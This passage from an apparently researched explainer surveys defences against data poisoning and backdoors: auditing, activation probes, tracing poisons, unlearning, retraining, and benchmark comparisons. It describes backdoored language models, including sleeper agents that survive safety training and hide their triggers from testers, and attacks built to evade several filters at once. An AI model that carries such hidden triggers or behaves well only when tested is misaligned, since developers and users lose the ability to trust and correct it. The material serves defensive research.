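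Searching a model for a behaviour without knowing what it is is called alignment auditing. Haselhorst and colleagues trace the term to 2025 work by Marks and colleagues, and describe the process as feasible but labour-intensive. Access to the training data should help, because an auditor who notices an odd answer can look for examples that might have caused it. Auditors who could only question Draganov and colleagues' poisoned models often became suspicious but seldom identified the hidden preference.

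Defenders can also monitor a model in use with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. The training data could be generic pairs of contrasting statements that did not reveal the trigger. But a probe has nothing to detect until a prompt activates the backdoor, so it is better suited to monitoring than to clearing a model for release.

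### Tracing a bad output to its training data

Once someone has seen a backdoor work, the developer has an input that produces the attacker's output. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for working back from that input to the poisoned training examples. The method groups training examples by their effect on the model's parameters, then estimates how likely the bad output would be without each group. If it would be just as likely, the method rules that group out. It then regroups the remaining examples and repeats the process until only the likely poison is left.

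Shan and colleagues report precision above 98.4% and recall above 96.8% across the attacks they tested. At those rates, the method would find 484 of 500 poisoned examples and wrongly flag about eight clean ones. It also withstood four countermeasures designed to defeat it.

*Delta-Influence* (2024) traces poisoned data with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) searches for attackers instead of examples. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, so the developer can't inspect the examples but may be able to identify the device responsible.

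Tracing begins only after an attack is discovered, and the developer needs an exact copy of the training data. If the data came from web links whose contents have since changed, the poisoned data may be gone, which is one reason to keep the snapshots and logs described earlier.

### Further training

The simplest repair is to continue training on clean data. Souly and colleagues found that this slowly weakened a backdoor, but clean examples don't contain the trigger, so the model's loss on them is about the same with or without the backdoor. The gradient therefore contains almost no information about how to remove the backdoor, and any forgetting is a side effect of other changes to the model.

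*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested whether standard safety training would remove planted backdoors. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect. Training against false triggers can teach a model to recognise the real one more precisely, so it behaves well on everything the developers try.

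Later methods aimed specifically at backdoors have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. It improved backdoor removal in the tested models and did not require knowledge of the trigger.

Lin and colleagues' (2026) method, Locphylax, plants a second backdoor with triggers that the defender knows, which draws the representations of the known and unknown backdoors together. It then trains the model to respond normally to the known triggers, which should disable the unknown backdoor too. Across several benchmarks, this cut the average attack success rate to 4.41% and kept clean accuracy within 0.5% of the original. That may be enough for a backdoor that inserts an insult, but an agent that ran an attacker's command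 on about one in 23 triggered prompts would still be dangerous.

Another approach is to disable the parts of the model that carry the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers could identify internal features that recognised the trigger almost perfectly, but disabling those features did not always stop the switch. Disabling other features, in the activations passed between layers, could suppress it. The researchers already knew the trigger, whereas a developer who didn't would have to find it first.

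### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen training examples without retraining from scratch. Ideally, the result is the same as that of training without those examples. Most practical methods for large networks only approximate this. One simple version takes small steps that increase the model's loss on the set of poisons $P$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta; P).$$

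A model can become worse at reproducing the poisoned examples while keeping some of what it learned from them. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several practical unlearning methods that had worked in other settings and found that they failed to remove the effects of multiple types of poisoning, including broad poisoning. They conclude that unlearning shows some promise but currently offers limited benefit over retraining.

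*MUBox* (2025) found more variation. It poisoned 2,500 or 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and gave each unlearning method the full list of poisons. Against flipped labels, a method called PGU maintained test accuracy with 2,500 poisons but not with 5,000. A method that pushes many parameters to zero gave the best balance between removing the poison and preserving accuracy. Results also differed between flipped labels and backdoors, so success against one attack is weak evidence of success against another.

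A developer would seldom have a full list of the poisoned examples. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) studied repair when only some of them are known. They built on SSD, a method that shrinks parameters that matter much more to the known poisoned examples than to the rest of the data. Since all the poisoned examples train the model to respond to the same trigger, weakening those parameters can also undo the effect of the ones nobody found. Schoepf and Foster's version removed poison more effectively than SSD and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

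This kind of unlearning can work better than retraining when the developer has found only some of the poisoned documents. If the developer deletes those and trains again, the remaining ones can plant the backdoor in the new model. Even if tracing found 96.8% of 25,000 poisoned documents, the other 800 would be more than enough to install the gibberish backdoor.

### Retraining from a trusted snapshot

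If the developer knows the trigger, they can test a repair by measuring the attack success rate before and after. They should also test variations of the trigger, since partial triggers often work. A good result does not rule out a second backdoor with a different trigger. If the trigger is unknown, or the list of poisons may be incomplete, the only sure remedy is to discard the model and train a new one from a snapshot that the attacker never touched.

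The snapshot has to include everything that shaped the model. If a contractor poisoned the fine-tuning data, the developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat the fine-tuning without that contractor's work, which takes fairly little compute. If the poison was in the pretraining data, repeating the fine-tuning would start from a model that already has the backdoor.

Going back to a copy of the model saved partway through pretraining is unlikely to help remove a backdoor. When 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the data, the model encounters the first one, on average, after only 0.4% of the run, and any copy saved after that might already contain part of the backdoor. The developer would have to repeat nearly all of pretraining on an older dataset, and would need a reliable record showing that the dataset predates the attack.

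## Comparing and combining defences under the same attack

A developer can't choose a defence by the lowest published attack success rate alone. Razmi and colleagues found that DP-SGD cut some backdoors to 1% success or less, and Hayase and colleagues found the same for SPECTRE, but the two studies used different triggers and training set-ups. Other papers differ in how many poisons they allow, whether the developer trains a whole network or adapts an existing one, and whether the attacker knows about the defence. Any of these differences can change attack success as much as a strong defence does.

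### How far the setting moves attack success

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, measured this for four attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers. They reproduced each attack in close to its original setting, then changed one part of the setting at a time. They used no defences and ran 100 trials for most results. The table gives attack success rates. The convex polytope attack surrounds its target picture with several poisons. ResNet-18 is a widely used 18-layer image network.

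| Setting | Frog attack | Convex polytope | Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard training, with random crops and flips | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (no change in setting) | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 in 255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Network pretrained on different pictures | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
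| Attacker doesn't know the type of network | 4% | 16% | 86% (no change in setting) | 2% |
| Target picture mirrored at test time | 7% | 40% | – | – |

(The 12% in the second row appears as 19% elsewhere in the paper.)

Random crops and flips are routine in training image classifiers, and they can cut the success rate of Turner and colleagues' backdoor from 86% to 1%. A team that tested the backdoor without them, then added them along with a new defence, could wrongly credit the defence with that drop. The success rate also depends on the trigger's appearance. It fell to 2% when Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the backdoor's small corner pattern with another of the same size.

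Two results at the same poisoning rate may not be comparable if the training sets differ in size. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1% while they increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The convex polytope attack's success fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. The ranking of the two attacks therefore reversed as the training set grew.

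They then built a benchmark with fixed limits on the number of poisons and the size of the pixel changes. When the developer trained a whole CIFAR-10 network from scratch, each of the four attacks in the table succeeded less than 3% of the time. The clean-label attack Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the developer retrained only the last layer of a network the attacker knew. Its success rate fell to 8.5% when the attacker didn't know the network, and to 2.3% when the developer trained from scratch. A defence tested in that last setting would look excellent, because the attack rarely succeeds there even without a defence.

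The benchmark lets an attacker poison 25 of every 250 pictures in a class, which Schwarzschild and colleagues consider generous. They searched Google Images for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and the largest single source supplied 5 to 14 of the first 100 results.

### Gradient matching against filters and noise

Gradient matching did much better than the other attacks in the from-scratch benchmark, with an average success rate of 26%. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced the attack. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to label one photograph of an otter "Labrador". Adding that photograph to the training data with the false label would probably work, but a reviewer could see the mistake. The attacker instead makes small changes to correctly labelled pictures of Labradors, so that training on them moves the parameters in nearly the same direction as training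 on the mislabelled otter would.

The attack succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on ImageNet with 0.05% of the training images poisoned. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on other images fell by about 0.1 percentage points.

Geiping and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains by anticipating the training method. On CIFAR-10, the attack always succeeded when the developer trained without random crops and flips. Adding them cut the success rate to 32.5%. When the attacker also used random crops and flips while designing the poison, the rate rose to about 91%.

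They then tested an outlier filter on 2,000 poisons, all from one CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 pictures. Of the 1,000 pictures the filter removed, 467 were poisons, compared with an average of 400 if the pictures had been removed at random. This lowered the share of poison in the class only from 40% to 38%. The poisons were spread out like clean pictures in the network's representations, whereas the frog attack puts its poisons beside the target. The test was also a difficult one, because poison made up far more of the class than most filters are designed for.

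Removing even a large share of the training data at random may not stop the attack. In a small test on ImageNet, the attack succeeded in all five runs when researchers discarded half of the data, and in three of five when they discarded 70%.

Private training worked better but reduced accuracy much more. To get attack success below 15% on CIFAR-10, the researchers had to add so much noise that it lowered validation accuracy (accuracy on clean pictures held back from training) by over 20%. Like Borgnia and colleagues, they clipped the average gradient of each batch instead of each example's gradient, so proper DP-SGD might give a different result. They also found that an attacker could counter this defence by adding similar noise while designing the poison.

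### Two defences designed for subtle poison

Many of the same researchers then turned the attack into a defence. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted adversarial training, which normally teaches a model to resist altered inputs at test time. Their version, adversarial poisoning, generates new poison throughout training:

1. Split each batch at random, using about three-quarters of the pictures as practice poisons and the rest as practice targets.
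2. Choose a false label for the targets, and run a few steps of a known attack to alter the practice poisons.
3. Train on the whole batch with its correct labels.

The network learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poison. The developer doesn't need to know which picture a real attacker has chosen, or to have any trusted data. On CIFAR-10, the defence cut gradient matching's success rate from 90% to 0%, but running an attack on every batch increased training time from 16 minutes to 254.

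Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, used a faster method. Gradient-matching poison depends on precise pixel changes, so disturbing those pixels can break it. For each picture $x_i$, their defence looks for the largest disturbance that hardly changes the network's answer:

$$\epsilon_i = \arg\min_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \zeta}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x_i+\epsilon)\,\|\,f(x_i)\big) - \lambda\|\epsilon\|_2.$$

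Here $f$ gives the network's predicted probabilities, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the disturbance changes them. The second term favours larger disturbances, while $\zeta$ limits the change to any one pixel. The developer calculates this "friendly noise" once, after five passes through the data, and adds it to the pictures. During training, the developer also adds new random noise to each picture on every pass. The method targets poison made with small pixel changes, and Liu and colleagues leave more visible attacks to other filters.

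### One set of defences, three attacks

Both teams compared their defences with older ones, using ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The table combines their results for three attacks. Each cell gives attack success, clean accuracy and training time. The gradient-matching results come from Liu and colleagues, as does the friendly-noise result for Bullseye Polytope. The rest come from Geiping and colleagues' 2021 paper. The teams used different hardware, so training times are comparable only within a column.

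| Defence | Gradient matching, whole network trained | Bullseye Polytope, last layer retrained | Visible patch, whole network trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75%, 93.5%, – | 100%, 92.0%, 8 min | 70%, 91.8%, 17 min |
| Activation Clustering | 45%, 87.7%, 61 min | 0%, 91.3%, 7 min | 80%, 81.1%, 29 min |
| Spectral Signatures | – | 0%, 92.1%, 9 min | 69%, 77.3%, 23 min |
| Deep k-NN | 75%, 93.7%, 175 min | 75%, 91.9%, 209 min | 73%, 91.3%, 166 min |
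| Differentially private training | 5%, 75.7%, 38 min | 85%, 69.8%, 8 min | 50%, 69.3%, 18 min |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 60%, 92.0%, 157 min | 5%, 77.8%, 42 min | – |
| Adversarial poisoning | 0%, 91.3%, 270 min | 10%, 88.6%, 40 min | 26%, 91.4%, 17 min |
| Friendly noise with random noise | 0%, 91.5%, 37 min | 35%, 79.4%, – | – |

The ranking of the defences changes with the attack. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures stopped Bullseye Polytope completely, with almost no loss of accuracy, but were useless against the patch attack. Private training did well against gradient matching but badly against Bullseye Polytope. Geiping and colleagues expected the last-layer setting to favour filters, because the poisons gather around the target and a defence that changes training can affect only one layer. They also gave the filters the exact number of poisons.

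The adversarial poisoning row is the most consistent, although its entry in the last column comes from a different procedure. Optimising a worst-case patch took six hours and worked poorly, so the best version instead pasted pieces of other training pictures into each picture. This method is CutMix, one of the mixing methods that Borgnia and colleagues tested.

Most of these success rates come from only 20 trials. A defence that stopped all 20 attacks could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%, so differences between 0%, 5% and 10% are weak evidence that one defence is better than another. The better defences differ more clearly in accuracy and time. Friendly noise achieved the same result as adversarial poisoning against gradient matching in about a seventh of the time.

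The loss of accuracy also depends on the setting. Adversarial poisoning lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points in the 2021 paper, with 40 training passes, and by 2.2 points in Liu and colleagues' test, with 80.

Liu and colleagues also tested eight published defences against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack on image classifiers that hides its trigger from anyone inspecting the training images. This attack is unrelated to the language-model study *Sleeper Agents*. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 83.5% of the time, and the classifier's accuracy on clean images was 91.6%.

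| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, stronger setting | 9.1% | 86.2% |
| Differentially private training | 13.1% | 70.0% |
| Activation Clustering | 15.2% | 72.4% |
| Friendly noise with random noise | 21.5% | 89.8% |
| EPIC, weaker setting | 23.9% | 89.6% |
| Spectral Signatures | 37.2% | 89.9% |
| Neural Cleanse | 85.1% | 92.3% |

During training, EPIC drops pictures whose gradients are far from those of other pictures. A developer willing to lose five points of accuracy would choose its stronger setting, while one who could lose only two would choose friendly noise or the weaker setting.

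Both papers present the researchers' own defence favourably, and small experimental choices can make it look better. For example, Liu and colleagues report that friendly noise cut the success of another attack, MetaPoison, from 45% to 20%. But they used random crops and flips only in the defended runs, which may account for part of the drop.

### Attackers who know the defence

Poison designed for ordinary training may fail against a defence simply because the training method has changed. Geiping and colleagues point out that a new learning rate could have the same effect. In their 2021 tests, the attacker therefore trained a model with the same defence and, wherever possible, designed poison for that model. Adversarial poisoning, a defence that trains the model on practice poison, still worked well. It reduced the hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate from 56% to 25% when the practice poison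 came from the same attack, and to 3% when it came from gradient matching, a stronger attack.

An attacker can try to adapt to the random noise in Liu and colleagues' defence by sampling some of the possible noise patterns, just as Geiping and colleagues sampled crops and flips. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they argue that nobody could adapt because even the simplest two-valued noise has $2^p$ possible patterns for a picture with $p$ pixels. When they tested this kind of attack, Sleeper Agent's success against the defence rose from 21.5% to about 31%, a difference that could easily be chance, so their experiment supports the defence better than their argument does.

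### Shared benchmarks for backdoors

Shared benchmarks can prevent some of these problems by running every method with the same code and data. BackdoorBench, first released in 2022, does this for attacks and defences on image classifiers. For language models, the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes BackdoorLLM as one of the first such benchmarks. BackdoorLLM covers poisoned data, direct changes to a model's weights, changes to its internal activations and attacks on its written reasoning. Its results indicate that backdoors work on a range of models and that larger models may be more vulnerable to some of them. Experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Graf and colleagues gave conflicting results on the effect of size, and neither finding helps a developer choose a defence.

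Some researchers get a fairer comparison by using one model throughout. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests several attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, so that differences between models can't be mistaken for effects of the trigger or the poisoning rate. It then applies two defences: CROW, which repairs the model, and CleanGen, which works from outside it. However, a ranking from one model, or from two closely related ones, may not apply to others.

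### What a second filter adds

Since no defence did best against every attack, a developer might use several. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same poisons. Suppose two filters each miss 20%. If their errors are independent, the share that passes both is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%.$$

If two filters each miss 20% of poisons and they miss exactly the same ones, the second filter adds nothing. Of 2,500 copies of the gibberish backdoor, 500 would get through, which was more than enough to work in Souly and colleagues' tests. If the filters' errors were independent, only 100 would get through, which was too few.

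Most pairs of filters probably fall in between. If the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the share of documents that passes both is $0.04 + 0.16\rho$. Fewer than 250 of these 2,500 documents would pass both only if $\rho$ were below 0.375.

Adding a second filter can also discard more clean data. If each filter wrongly flags 5% of clean examples, together they remove 5% when they flag the same ones and 9.75% when their errors are independent. Filters that catch different poisoned examples may therefore also remove more clean data.

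An attacker can deliberately make several filters fail together if they rely on the same signal. Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE all depend on poisons standing apart in a network's representations, which Qi and colleagues' adaptive attack is designed to prevent. Against the version of that attack that uses a blended image, the three filters together would catch at most 20.2% of the 150 poisons, even if no two caught the same one, leaving about 120 in place.

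Defences that use different kinds of evidence should overlap less in what they catch. A hash check catches changes made after signing, even when the data looks ordinary, and a content filter may catch poison that was present before signing. Baracaldo and colleagues' source-by-source testing combines two kinds of evidence by using provenance to group the data and accuracy to judge each group.

### Experiments that combine protections

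Some experiments have combined protections within one training method. In Xu and colleagues' text classifiers, using clipping and noise together cut the attack's success rate on short questions to 30.8%, far below the rate with either alone. If the two had worked independently, about 76% of attacks would have succeeded, so each made the other more effective.

In Liu and colleagues' defence, combining friendly noise with random noise mainly preserved accuracy. With friendly noise alone, gradient matching had a 10% success rate and the network was 91.7% accurate. Gaussian noise alone stopped every attack, but accuracy was 89.5%. Using both at half strength also stopped every attack, with 91.5% accuracy. The combination was not clearly better when the random noise was uniform. Uniform noise alone gave 0% attack success and 91.6% accuracy, while adding friendly noise gave 5% and 91.9%.

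Geiping and colleagues also tested adversarial poisoning as a defence at two stages of training. Bullseye Polytope always succeeded against an undefended network, 20% of the time when they defended only the pretrained network, and 10% of the time when they defended the retraining too. Over 20 trials, the last two results differ by only two attacks, so defending the retraining may not have helped.

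These experiments combine parts of one method or repeat it at another stage. In their main comparisons, both teams tested separate defences one at a time, and neither reports results for a combination such as a filter followed by private training. The order could matter, because Activation Clustering needs a network that has learned the backdoor, and private training may prevent that. A developer would therefore do better to filter with an ordinary network before training the final one privately. A weak first filter could also make the poisoning harder for the second defence to counter. Against 125 single-pixel poisons, Spectral Signatures removed clean pictures and kept the poisons, which raised the poisoning rate in the remaining data.

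A proper test of two defences would compare four cases: no defence, each defence alone, and both together, with poison designed for each case. At 20 trials per case, that means 80 final training runs, plus the runs needed to design the poison. This is manageable for CIFAR-10, where ordinary training takes about 15 minutes. For language models, it would mean training more models than the 72 in Souly and colleagues' main pretraining experiment.
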